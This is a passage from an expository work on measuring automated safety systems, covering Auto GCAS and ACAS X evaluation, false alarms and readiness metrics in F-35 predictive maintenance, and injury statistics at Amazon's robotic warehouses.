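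The developers had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collisions. The first means that the system must not endanger an aircraft that was safe, which corresponds to induced risk in ACAS X. The second means that it must not interfere with normal flying, which for fighter pilots includes flying low and diving towards the ground. Preventing crashes comes third because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and they might soon do so if it kept interrupting low-level training. In the formula, p therefore becomes the share of dangerous moments when the system is on.

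The developers defined a nuisance activation by its timing, not just by whether the pilot disliked it. An activation was a nuisance if the system took over while the pilot still had time to make a recovery that felt normal. Test pilots flew dives and low passes over terrain, and engineers compared when the pilots would have pulled up with when the system did. To avoid nuisances, the automatic recovery has to start later than a pilot would choose, but early enough to clear the ground.

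The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving more than ten pilots and a similar number of aircraft. In one well-known case, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft dived towards the ground. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

Counting a save requires judging whether the aircraft would have crashed without the system. That is easy when the pilot is unconscious and seconds from the ground, but harder when an alert pilot might have been about to pull up. A count of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. To evaluate the system fully, the Air Force would need the number of those crashes, the number of nuisance activations and the share of flying time with the system switched off.

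### Checking the simulations in service

Simulating millions of encounters makes the random error in a risk ratio very small, but doesn't reduce errors in the encounter model. If pilots make unexpected turns too rarely in the model, simulating more encounters will not correct this. TCAS had a risk ratio of about 0.09 in the comparison published by Kochenderfer and colleagues in 2012 and 0.036 in the one published a year later. The difference is presumably due more to the simulations than to TCAS. ACAS X had about half the risk of TCAS in both, so the comparison between the systems seems more reliable than either system's absolute risk ratio.

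The version of ACAS X in the 2012 comparison issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on parallel approaches, because the developers had not included such approaches in the model they used to calculate its table. They later developed ACAS Xo, a variant with a separate table for operations like these.

RTCA, a US organisation that writes standards for aviation electronics, published a standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018 and one for larger unmanned aircraft in 2020. Manufacturers can build to these standards and seek approval, but airlines with a working TCAS have little reason to replace it, and TCAS remains the usual equipment on airliners. The developers later changed the version of ACAS X described in the published results from 2013.

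As airlines adopt ACAS X, the most practical check would be to compare how pilots respond to it and to TCAS in similar encounters. The encounters have to be similar because ACAS X should remove many of the alerts that pilots tend to ignore, which would raise its compliance rate even if no pilot behaved differently. About 400 advisories from each system would usually be enough to detect a rise in compliance from 55% to 65%. At the European alert rate, collecting them would take roughly three million flight hours with TCAS, and perhaps seven million with ACAS X if it does alert 59% less often. Comparing collision rates would take 300 million hours.

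## Predictive maintenance on military aircraft: availability and false alarms

Aircraft also produce alerts for the people who repair them. Predictive maintenance uses data from a machine to fix it shortly before it breaks. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, states that the US Department of Defense spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapons, and mostly either services them on a schedule or waits for something to fail. Scheduled work often replaces parts with plenty of life left. Waiting avoids that waste, but then aircraft break down just before or during a mission.

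The armed services judge maintenance mainly by availability, the share of aircraft ready to fly. An aircraft with an undetected fault counts as available, and the time maintenance staff spend dismissing false alarms barely appears in the usual figures.

### From sensor data to a repair

Sensors on an engine or gearbox record quantities such as vibration, temperature and oil pressure. A model compares the readings with those from parts that later failed and estimates the risk of failure, for example a 12% chance that a bearing will fail within 50 flight hours. A person or a preset rule then decides whether to do nothing, inspect the bearing or replace it.

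Whether to inspect a part depends on how long the inspection takes and how much harm a failure would do, as well as on the risk of failure. Suppose an inspection takes one hour and always finds a failing bearing, and an unexpected failure takes 20 more hours of work to fix than a planned replacement. Inspecting then saves time on average whenever the risk is above 1/20, or 5%. If the failure could bring down the aircraft, the crew should inspect at a much lower risk and accept more false alarms.

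Predicting a failure is harder than diagnosis, in which software reports that a part has failed and tries to identify which one. Military aircraft use both, and both can send a maintainer to inspect a part with nothing wrong with it.

### How the military measures readiness

The mission capable rate is the percentage of time that aircraft can fly and perform at least one of their missions, and the fully mission capable rate is the percentage of time that they can perform all of them. Both rates count only aircraft in a squadron's possession, which excludes those at a depot for major work. Suppose that of 100 aircraft, 60 are mission capable, 25 are broken at their base and 15 are at the depot. The mission capable rate is 60/85, or 71%. If the squadrons send ten of the broken aircraft to the depot, the rate rises to 60/75, or 80%, even though no aircraft have been repaired.

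The services also track the average number of flight hours between critical failures, which are failures that make an aircraft unsafe to fly or unable to complete one of its missions. Another measure, maintenance hours per flight hour, is the amount of hands-on work an aircraft needs for each hour it flies.

The F-35 stealth fighter has requirements for both availability and false alarms. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E, 2024) reported that the Air Force version, the F-35A, averaged 10.1 flight hours between critical failures across the fleet from December 2018 to September 2019, against a requirement of 20. The public version of the report is heavily redacted.

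Some critical failures come to light during a mission. F-35As averaged 17.1 flight hours between these, against a requirement of 34.4. DOT&E converts such figures into the chance of completing a mission with the same exponential formula that gives the rule of three. For a typical flight of 2.5 hours:

Required: e^(−2.5/34.4) ≈ 0.93

Measured: e^(−2.5/17.1) ≈ 0.86

So the chance of a mission-critical failure on a typical flight was about 14%, twice what the requirement allows.

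The F-35 did better on maintenance hours. Fleet averages for its three versions ranged from 5.0 to 8.8 per flight hour, under the limit of nine. But repairs of critical failures took more than twice as long as required. The results differ partly because maintenance hours count only active work, whereas repair time includes the hours an F-35 may have to stand while a sealant or stealth coating cures.

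### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a model monitors 10,000 parts, of which 1% are about to fail. It catches 90% of the failing parts and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones.

| | About to fail | Healthy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are real, even though the model is not especially bad. Healthy parts outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce more alerts than the real failures do. If only 0.1% of parts were about to fail, fewer than 2% of alerts would be real.

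If the model caught all 100 failing parts, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 17%, whereas cutting the error rate on healthy parts from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. Overall accuracy is again misleading, because this model classifies 95% of parts correctly, while one that never raised an alert would classify 99% correctly.

A buyer should ask what a supplier means by "false alarm rate". In this example, it could mean the 5% of healthy parts that the model flags or the 85% of alerts that are false. The F-35 programme uses a third measure, the number of flight hours between false alarms.

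A system whose alerts are mostly false may still be worth having. A crew that follows the alerts inspects 585 parts instead of 10,000 and finds 90 of the 100 failures. Using the time figures from the bearing example, the crew spends 585 hours on inspections and saves 1,800. The result is much less favourable if the crew replaces each flagged part without inspecting it first.

### What false alarms do to maintenance

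Replacing every part the model flags would mean removing 495 good parts. Each removal uses a spare and risks damaging a connector or leaving a fastener loose. If 2% of removals introduced a fault, the unnecessary removals would create about ten new faults, as many as the model missed.

Doors and covers, including the panels that crews often open for maintenance, were among the top five sources of critical failures on the F-35. DOT&E does not say how many of those failures came from unnecessary work. Its fiscal year 2024 annual report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, notes that repair shops sometimes test a removed component and find that it never failed. The causes of these unnecessary removals include incorrect diagnostics, gaps in training, and maintainers' errors.

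False alarms also lead people to dismiss alerts, as nuisance alerts do with pilots. In the example, a supervisor who dismissed every alert would be right 85% of the time but would miss all 90 failures the model had detected. As with any measure of reliance, the squadron has to count dismissals of real and false alerts separately.

### False alarms on the F-35

The F-35's Prognostic Health Management system uses sensors to record faults during flight. After landing, crews download the data to the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), the software that squadrons use to manage maintenance, order parts and track the remaining life of components. ALIS generates a work order for each fault, and another application tries to identify the component responsible.

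The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) is the watchdog group that obtained the redacted test report. Its *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* discusses ALIS under a heading about artificial intelligence, but that label fits most of the system poorly. ALIS is largely a logistics database, and the way it detects faults, assigns them codes and opens work orders is mainly conventional automation. Its prognostic algorithms are closer to AI because they estimate the remaining life of components and should become more accurate as data accumulate. However, the programme had delivered few of them, 16 for the aircraft and 63 for propulsion, in various states of maturity. The F-35 is therefore better evidence about automated diagnosis than about machine learning, though false alarms burden maintainers in the same way whichever software produces them.

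The requirement for the F-35 was at least 50 flight hours between false alarms, but all three versions averaged less than one. US F-35s flew more than 46,000 hours in the test period, so they must have produced more than 46,000 false alarms, compared with the roughly 920 that the requirement would have allowed.

DOT&E found that only three of these false alarms indicated a safety-critical failure during flight. Supervisors signed off about 95% of the false alarms without anyone working on the aircraft, and the other 5% took an average of one hour each to rule out. This troubleshooting took about 2,300 hours in total, or three minutes per flight hour, which is small compared with the five to nine hours of hands-on maintenance.

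The paperwork may have taken longer. If a supervisor needed five minutes (an invented figure) to check and sign off each of the remaining false alarms, the total would be about 3,600 hours. Hands-on maintenance hours do not include this time. The F-35 also has a limit on the number of hands-on maintainers per aircraft, but no limit on the number of people who schedule work and keep records, and they handled most of the false alarms.

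The sign-offs are also a safety concern. Contractors' engineers on the base had information that helped them tell which fault codes needed action, but military maintainers lacked it. A supervisor facing many codes that usually mean nothing could easily sign off one that needs action.

The programme added filters to ALIS to remove known false alarms before they became work orders, and had been refining them since before the tests began. Many false alarms still got through, partly because new software or hardware on the aircraft tended to produce new ones before anyone had updated the filters. Because a filter that is too broad will also remove real faults, filters need to be tested both for false alarms they miss and for real faults they remove.

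### Missed faults and the people who report them

The F-35's fault detection rate is the number of faults the system detects divided by the number it should have detected. Analysts learn about a missed fault only if a person notices and reports it.

The F-35A had a detection rate of 87%, while the F-35B and F-35C both met their 98% requirement. But pilots reported 36% of the F-35A's mission-critical failures, compared with 16% of the F-35B's and 3% of the F-35C's. DOT&E therefore warns that the higher detection rates may be optimistic.

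A system's measured detection rate rises when pilots report fewer of the faults it missed. Suppose a system detects 870 of 1,000 faults in each of two squadrons. If pilots in the first squadron report all 130 missed faults, its measured rate is 87%. If pilots in the second report only 18, its measured rate is 870/888, or 98%, and that squadron looks safer even though the system missed just as many faults there.

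These omissions matter because the missed faults were often serious. On the F-35A, 74% of the confirmed misses were critical failures, and most of those affected a mission. DOT&E notes that a missed fault can leave a pilot flying without knowing that a critical component has failed. That aircraft would still count as mission capable.

Software failures are even easier to miss. Pilots sometimes have to reset the F-35's mission systems in flight, which could be very dangerous in combat. According to *F-35 Lightning II*, DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025, ALIS cannot record these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them. As a result, the reliability figures do not accurately reflect the instability. DOT&E had recommended automatic recording in each of the three previous years.

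### Time spent on ALIS

The test team surveyed maintainers about individual tasks. Even when everything worked, maintainers spent an average of 43% of their task time using ALIS or waiting for it. When a task had at least two problems, such as a crash and a shortage of staff, the share rose to 51%. Maintainers reported that ALIS crashed or failed in 29% of the survey responses.

Any system would take some of this time, since someone has to record repairs. But maintainers did not trust ALIS, and all three US test squadrons kept separate records of important information by hand. One screen might show a panel as installed while another showed it as removed, so someone had to check the aircraft. Another application could list a component's inspection as overdue on one page while a different page showed that the component had life remaining.

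The paperwork also affected inspections. On a carrier launching aircraft every 90 minutes, F-35C crews could not complete ALIS records in time for an aircraft to land and fly again at the next launch. In 23 of 25 such cases they used a "hot seat" procedure, which leaves out part of the standard inspection and servicing between flights. DOT&E reports no harm from this, but a count of flights would show that the squadron had kept to its schedule without revealing the reduced checks.

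These findings are several years old. The military is replacing ALIS with ODIN, and maintainers say the new hardware is faster, although that hardware was still running ALIS software at the time of the 2024 report. DOT&E gave no updated false alarm rate in its two later annual reports, so it is hard to say how much that problem has improved.

### Reclassified failures

A reliability figure can also improve because someone changes what it counts. According to DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* chapter for fiscal year 2014, the measure that had improved most by 2014 was flight hours between "design controllable" failures, meaning those due to design flaws. It was a contract measure with no military requirement. All nine reliability measures that had one were still below target.

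Part of the improvement came from reclassifying failures of nut plates, the fixed nuts that hold the screws of removable panels. Nut plates were among the parts that failed most often. In June 2013 the programme moved their failures from "inherent" to "induced", according to the test office's text as reposted on the blog bestfighter4canada (2015). Induced failures are caused by something other than the design, such as a mechanic's mistake, so they do not count against it.

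Suppose aircraft have 100 inherent failures in 1,000 flight hours, an average of one every 10 hours. If 30 of them are nut plate failures and the programme reclassifies those as induced, the average rises to one every 14.3 hours. Reliability appears to improve by 43%, but the maintainers still have 100 failures to repair.

Defense-Aerospace's *F-35 Program Massages Flight Test Results* reports that induced failures rose between September 2012 and April 2014 while inherent ones fell, even though the fleet was growing and flying more. POGO's *Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the programme also stopped counting failures of parts it planned to replace with a redesigned version, and began counting a series of unsuccessful fixes as a single repair. The measure was part of the manufacturer Lockheed Martin's contract, and metrics often become targets when they are written into contracts.

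A reasonable argument for the change was that a manufacturer should not have to answer for a part that a mechanic broke, and the new label may have been more accurate. But a panel fastener that often breaks during routine work could have a design problem. The programme could have avoided much of the dispute by recalculating earlier years under the new definition and also publishing the total number of failures. The repairs still had to be done under either label, and a decade later DOT&E still listed the curing time of nut-plate adhesive among the common maintenance problems that keep F-35s on the ground.

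### Readiness since 2021

The newest official figures, from GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), show that the mission capable rate of the US F-35 fleet fell from 67% to 44% between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, and the fully mission capable rate fell from 38% to 25%. Defence-industry.eu's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues* gives a 2025 mission capable rate of 38.6% for the F-35A and about 54% to 64% for the other two versions.

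Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline to scarce parts, corrosion work and the delivery of new aircraft that could not perform missions because their software was late. None of these is a false alarm problem, so blaming the decline on fault diagnosis would be wrong, as would crediting a predictive tool with a recovery that came from better supplies.

The fleet also grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800. If the rates applied to every aircraft, the number of mission-capable aircraft would have risen from roughly 300 to 350, even as the rate fell by a third. A commander planning an operation needs to know how many aircraft can fly, but the rate is better for judging maintenance, because buying more aircraft can raise the count.

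The Navy and Marine Corps have moved towards counts. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, explains that the two services began placing less emphasis on mission capable rates in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so GAO could no longer compare their aircraft with annual rate goals. The Army and Air Force still use rates, and in fiscal year 2024 they missed their goals for 25 of the 27 aircraft types GAO reviewed.

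### The newer tools and their missing metrics

The services have also been testing newer predictive tools, some of which use machine learning to find patterns in maintenance and sensor data. The Department of Defense issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and told the services to begin using it in 2007. In 2022, GAO found that the services had pilot projects on some weapons but were not regularly replacing parts based on forecasts.

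GAO also found that the services "generally lack metrics" for evaluating the results. Officials could describe successes but acknowledged that these came from limited experience. A list of successes leaves out the false alarms and the failures the tool missed.

GAO made 16 recommendations, eight of which concern metrics and monitoring. Each service should have a plan with specific metrics and goals, and should monitor and report the results. By GAO's updates of January 2026, only the Navy had done both:

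| Service | Plan with metrics and goals | Monitoring and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Open, possibly 2027 | Open, first programmes expected in fiscal 2027 |
| Marine Corps | Open | Open |
| Navy | Implemented | Implemented |
| Air Force | Open, expected by December 2025 | Open, expected by June 2026 |

GAO closes a recommendation only after confirming what the service has done, so a service with an open recommendation may still be measuring some results. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force had given GAO no new information by January 2026. But they have been using or testing these tools for years, and it is much harder to show that a tool reduced failures if nobody recorded the failure rate before introducing it.

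The Navy's metrics include scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. Since April 2025 it has had guidance for reporting them annually and a dashboard for tracking them. Separating the two kinds of maintenance is sensible because a good predictive tool should turn unscheduled repairs into scheduled ones. The total matters too, because a tool that cuts unscheduled work by 100 hours but adds 200 hours of scheduled work increases the workload.

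The average time between failures can also increase without accurate predictions. If crews replace every pump at half its usual age, they will see fewer pump failures and a longer average time between them, but will use about twice as many pumps. A model that flags many healthy pumps could produce the same improvement. Counting how many of the removed parts were actually failing would help distinguish accurate predictions from unnecessary replacements.

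None of the metrics GAO names directly measures safety. They do not distinguish a failed cockpit light from a failed flight control, and they omit dangerous faults the model missed and faults that maintenance introduced. They measure the effect on maintainers only in hours of work. A fuller set would include false alarms per maintainer, time spent on records, how often staff dismiss real alerts, and whether staff can still find a fault without the software's help. GAO lists its metrics as examples, so the Navy may already track some of the missing measures.

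### The services' case

GAO reports that Army and Navy officials gave examples of predictive maintenance "possibly" preventing accidents on the AH-64 Apache attack helicopter and the F/A-18 Super Hornet fighter. The uncertainty is much the same as in counting Auto GCAS saves. Inspecting the removed part can reduce it, since a badly cracked gear is much better evidence of a prevented accident than an alert followed by the removal of a gear that nobody inspected. Preventing even one crash could justify a great many inspections.

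Predicting failures can also make maintenance less disruptive. A crew that knows about a fault a week ahead can order the part and do the work during the day, instead of finding the fault an hour before take-off. Whether this makes maintainers' jobs easier depends on how the services use the time saved. GAO reports that temporary policies allow them to use it to reduce maintenance backlogs on other equipment, which may be a good use of the time but doesn't reduce the maintainers' workload.

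Availability is also a fair goal, because fighters that cannot fly are useless in an emergency and pilots need working aircraft to train. In the F-35's operational tests, maintenance problems prevented 13 of 20 trials of its main attack missions from using the planned formations of four aircraft of the same version. Availability also includes a basic safety condition, since an aircraft must be safe to fly to count as mission capable.

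That condition covers only known faults. Alerts become unwelcome to a commander under pressure to raise availability, because taking an aircraft out of service lowers the rate immediately. Ignoring alerts or filtering them out keeps the rate up, at least until something fails. The services therefore need to measure missed faults as well as availability, particularly when they make the software less sensitive.

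### Spare parts and the credit for availability

Repairing an aircraft requires a diagnosis, a part, a qualified technician and time. Better predictions may do little for availability if the bottleneck is parts, technicians or time. Maurer reports that shortages of parts and trained maintainers affect many military aircraft. Only two technicians are trained to do one kind of maintenance on the B-2 stealth bomber.

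DOT&E separates F-35s that are waiting for parts from those undergoing maintenance. Since 2015, the group waiting for parts has varied more in size, and DOT&E concluded that increasing the supply of spares was the best way to raise availability in the near term. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2022, flight hours between part removals rose by 15 to 20% for all three versions of the aircraft, but DOT&E saw little apparent effect on availability.

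A hypothetical squadron wears out ten pumps a month and receives eight. A perfect model would identify all ten in advance, but the squadron would still be two pumps short. If the squadron replaced a pump at every alert and half the alerts were false, about four of its eight new pumps would go into aircraft that did not need them. The pumps removed from those aircraft might return to stock, but only after someone had tested them. When spares are scarce, a predictive tool with many false alarms can therefore reduce availability.

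Prediction could also help with supply. Officials in the F-35 programme office told GAO that maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more, rather than using data to predict when to order. Earlier orders can reduce delays if the manufacturer can fill them. But some important parts, such as the cockpit canopy, are in short supply because industry cannot make or repair enough of them.

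The F-35 programme now has a target mission capable rate of 80% by 2030. Its plan requires about $13.7 billion more than the services had intended to spend through fiscal year 2031, including $7.3 billion for spares and repair materials. The plan also includes faster depot repairs, better staffing and new maintenance tools. If the rate rises, the overall figure will not show how much the tools contributed.

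Introducing a tool in stages would give a much better answer. The services could choose at random which squadrons receive it first, keep the supply of parts similar for all of them, and compare unexpected failures of the monitored parts per flight hour. Time out of service for maintenance should fall if crews find faults sooner, and time spent waiting for parts should fall if crews order them earlier. The comparison should also count the healthy parts each squadron removed and the faults the software missed but people later found.

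## Amazon's robotic warehouses: throughput and worker injuries

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots and, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), about 1.58 million employees, not all of them in warehouses. The robots let each warehouse worker handle far more items an hour, and Amazon says they also make the work safer. Unions and a US Senate committee say its workers get hurt far too often. Both sides rely heavily on the injury records Amazon files with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, so much of their dispute is about how to classify, divide and compare the same injuries.

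### Bringing the shelves to the worker

In a conventional warehouse, a worker walks the aisles with an order, takes each item off a shelf and puts it in a container. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) treats the walking as waste. In *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*, Anway says that people in Amazon's conventional buildings often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete.

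Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, and its wheeled robots carry whole shelf units to workers who stay at their stations. "Stowers" fill the shelves with new stock, and "pickers" take out the items customers have ordered. When a worker finishes with one unit, the robot drives it away and another robot brings the next. The workers no longer walk to the shelves, but they still bend, reach and sometimes climb a stepladder. Many of the robots stay in restricted areas, so the main concern is the strain of the job rather than collisions with robots.

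*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes how warehouses track workers' pace by comparing data from their handheld devices with productivity targets. Anway cites a union report that a timer starts after each scanned item and that managers can discipline workers for gaps between scans. Amazon denies using quotas.

The productivity gains are large. Anway cites New York Times figures of around 100 items an hour before the robots and 300 to 400 with them. One stower, Candace Dixon, had to place an item every 11 seconds, or about 327 an hour. She handled nearly 100,000 items in two months and left with bulging discs in her back. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* reports that warehouse automation increases productivity by up to two- to four-fold. These figures don't all measure the same thing, because a warehouse where workers pick three times as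 fast won't ship three times as many packages if packing and loading stay the same.

Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) describes Amazon's DeepFleet, a set of AI models that directs robot traffic and, according to Amazon, has cut the robots' travel time by 10%. This operational metric doesn't measure the effects on people at the stations. If shelves arrive sooner, workers may lose a few seconds of rest between shelves.

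Other models decide where to store each item. According to the National Safety Council, the risk of strain depends on where an item sits in the shelf unit, and Amazon changed its planning software at some robotic sites to account for this. Amazon says its models now move more of the work to between mid-thigh and mid-chest height, where lifting is easiest. Robotic arms now do some of the sorting and lifting, but Amazon only began testing the first of them, Robin, in 2021. The best injury research covers earlier years, so it provides much more evidence about shelf-carrying robots and the pace of work than about today's AI.

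### The study of 141 fulfilment centres

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran published that research in the journal *ILR Review* in April 2025. They compared injuries at robotic and conventional Amazon fulfilment centres, using annual records from 141 centres between 2016 and 2020. They classed an injury as severe if the employee missed days of work and non-severe otherwise. An injury that led only to light duty, meaning easier or restricted tasks, therefore counted as non-severe.

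Robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries than non-robotic ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. The drop in severe injuries makes sense because the robots remove long walks and some heavy lifting. The researchers attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to more intense work on the tasks that people still do.

The researchers tested this explanation using busy periods such as Black Friday and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. Injuries rise everywhere in those weeks, partly because people work longer hours, so the researchers combined three comparisons: strains and sprains with cuts, fractures and bruises; robotic centres with conventional ones; and busy periods with ordinary ones.

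In a hypothetical example, weekly strains rise during a sale from 20 to 32 at robotic centres and from 20 to 26 at conventional ones, while weekly cuts and bruises rise from 10 to 12 at each. Longer hours or inexperienced staff should raise both types of injury. Subtracting the increase in cuts and bruises leaves 10 extra strains at the robotic centres and 4 at the conventional ones. Something specific to robotic centres must explain the difference of 6, and faster repetitive work is an obvious candidate. The researchers did find a relative increase in strains and sprains at robotic centres in busy periods.

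They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic centres described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive and faster, with expected pick rates two to three times higher in some cases. Nobody verified the posts, and people who post about their jobs may not be typical.

The study has several limits. Amazon did not choose at random which centres would have robots, so the robotic ones may have differed in other ways, such as size, age or how busy they were. The records leave out injuries that nobody reported. They also end in 2020, when the pandemic changed how Amazon ran its warehouses.

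The definition of severity is also a problem, because whether someone misses work depends on the employer as well as the injury. One worker with a sprained wrist may go home for a week because the site has no easy tasks, while another with the same injury spends the week checking labels. If robotic centres had more light-duty work, some injuries would have been counted as non-severe instead of severe without being any milder.

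### Three headlines from the same injuries

The study's percentages alone don't show whether total injuries rose or fell. That depends on how many injuries of each kind there were to begin with. Take an invented warehouse with 4 severe and 3 non-severe injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, and suppose that robots also double each worker's output:

| | Before robots | With robots | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
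| Severe injuries per 100 workers | 4.0 | 2.4 | −40% |
| Non-severe injuries per 100 workers | 3.0 | 5.3 | +77% |
| All injuries per 100 workers | 7.0 | 7.7 | +10% |
| Output per worker | 1 | 2 | +100% |
| Injuries per package (before = 100) | 100 | 55 | −45% |

Amazon, a union and an investor could make different claims about injuries and all be correct, because each uses a different measure. Amazon could say that robots had cut severe injuries by 40%, the union could say that a worker's chance of injury had risen by 10%, and the investor could say that injuries per package had fallen by 45%.

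With a different starting mix, the union's headline would change. Total injuries rise only if the extra non-severe injuries outnumber the severe ones avoided:

0.77N > 0.40S

N/S > 0.52

N and S are the non-severe and severe injury rates before the warehouse introduced robots. A warehouse that started with 4 severe injuries and 1 non-severe injury would end up with fewer injuries overall.

The availability of light duty could explain only part of the rise in non-severe injuries at the hypothetical warehouse. Severe injuries fell by 1.6 and non-severe injuries rose by 2.3, so even if all 1.6 had been recorded as non-severe instead, about 0.7 new injuries would remain.

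Injuries per package is a useful measure for deciding how society should move its parcels, but a poor guide to whether a job is safe. If customers want a fixed number of packages, the warehouse needs 200 workers without robots and 100 with them. The 200 workers would have 14 injuries a year and the 100 would have 7.7, so fewer people get hurt. But half the jobs are gone, and each remaining worker is more likely to be injured than before. A manager can also improve the figure by making people work faster.

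### Conflicting figures for robotic sites

The Strategic Organizing Center (SOC), a coalition of labour unions, reported that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than its non-robotic sites. The investigative outlet Reveal found a similar gap in data from more than 150 warehouses, but Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) notes that the data show only a correlation. Amazon states that its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites in 2022, both for lost-time injuries, which make someone miss work, and for recordable injuries, which need more than basic first aid.

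Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The SOC counts an injury as serious if it leads to days off or light duty, so most injuries classed as non-severe in the study could count as serious in the SOC's figures. In the invented warehouse, "severe" injuries would fall by 40% and "serious" ones would rise by 10% if all the non-severe injuries led to light duty.

That still leaves most of the 54% unexplained. The study's two changes would raise serious injuries by 54% only if light-duty injuries outnumbered lost-time ones by about four to one at the non-robotic sites. Across Amazon in 2020, the ratio was about 1.25 to one, which would give an increase of about 25%. The remainder may come from the choice of sites and years. The SOC compared all robotic sites with all non-robotic ones in a single year, and the two groups may have done different kinds of work. Comparing the same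 building before and after robots arrive avoids this problem, and Reveal found that the serious injury rate at a site in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after they arrived. But that is only one site, and other things may have changed there too.

Amazon's claim for 2022 is harder to reconcile with the study. The lower lost-time rate fits the study's findings, but the lower recordable rate does not. By 2022, light-duty injuries across the company were nearly three times as common as lost-time injuries, so the changes the study found would have raised the recordable rate considerably. Robotic sites may have improved since 2020, or the non-robotic group may have included more dangerous types of building. Outsiders can't tell, because Amazon gave no rates and did not list the sites. OSHA publishes injury data for individual sites, so anyone could check the claim if Amazon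 also published when each site received its robots.

### Light duty and lost time

The company-wide figures show how much depends on whether light duty counts. These rates, from the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), cover Amazon's US warehouse and logistics sites and are per 100 full-time workers:

| Year | Lost time | Light duty | Other recordable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
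| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

Lost-time injuries fell by more than half in four years, light-duty injuries rose by about a third, and the total fell by about 10%. Amazon emphasizes lost-time injuries in its public reports. The Nation (2024) points out that Amazon left the light-duty rate out of one of those reports, although it must report that rate to OSHA.

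The choice of injury measure reverses how Amazon compares with other companies. In 2024, Amazon's general warehouses had 1.0 lost-time injuries per 100 workers, compared with about 1.5 at other US warehouses. But they had 4.9 light-duty injuries per 100 workers, roughly three times the rate elsewhere. Amazon may be preventing the worst injuries, or it may be better at finding easier work for injured people who would otherwise stay at home. The second explanation is not necessarily a criticism, because light duty can help workers who would lose pay by staying at home, but it would mean that the fall in lost-time injuries overstates the improvement in safety.

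Light-duty injuries are often significant, even though the injured workers still come in. Amazon's 29,070 light-duty cases in 2024 led to about 1.69 million days of restricted work, an average of 58 days each in which the worker couldn't do their normal job. Lost-time cases led to an average of 28 days off.

### The benchmark, the starting year and the hours

The Associated Press (2023) found that the SOC and Amazon gave the same 2022 injury rate for Amazon's warehouses, but the two disagree about what to compare it with.

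The SOC calculates that Amazon's warehouses had 6.2 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2024 and other companies' had 3.7, so Amazon's rate was about two-thirds higher. Amazon prefers official industry averages, which include its own workers. It employs 39% of US warehouse workers, so the average of the whole industry on the SOC's figures is roughly:

0.39 × 6.2 + 0.61 × 3.7 ≈ 4.7

Amazon's rate is only about a third higher than that average. Amazon has also compared itself with the average for sites with more than 1,000 employees. It accounts for 79% of the employment at sites of that size, so this mostly compares Amazon with itself, although comparing large sites with each other is sensible in principle. Amazon objects that competitors report their injuries under different industry codes. If so, the rate for other companies is uncertain too, but a great many injuries would have to be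 missing from their rate for the different codes alone to explain the difference.

The starting year matters as much as the benchmark. Amazon measures progress from 2019. Its US injury rate was 7.6 in 2021, and TechHQ's *Half of US warehouse injuries in 2021 was at Amazon* (2022) quotes the company as saying this was more than 13% below 2019, which puts the 2019 rate at about 8.7. The SOC starts from 6.6 in 2020, the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. By 2024 the rate had fallen by about 31% since 2019 and 10% since 2020.

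In its latest safety data, for 2025, Amazon reports that the recordable rate at its US general warehouses fell by 16% in a year, while the lost-time rate did not change. A 16% fall from the SOC's figure of 6.2 would give about 5.2, still some 40% above the 2024 rate at other companies' warehouses. Amazon doesn't separate robotic sites from the rest in these data.

Injury rates also depend on how workers are counted. Amazon's US sites had 39,062 recordable injuries in 2024 among an average of 819,757 employees, or 4.8 per 100 people. Many of those employees worked part-time or for part of the year, so the total hours worked equaled 649,293 full-time jobs, which gives the SOC's rate of 6.0 per 100. The second rate is fairer because it accounts for how long people were at risk.

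The SOC found that Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day 2024, about a third more than the 770 of the week before, but this comparison doesn't account for hours worked. If employees worked a third more hours that week, the risk per hour did not change. Without the hours, the weekly count can't show whether reducing overtime or slowing the pace of work would prevent injuries.

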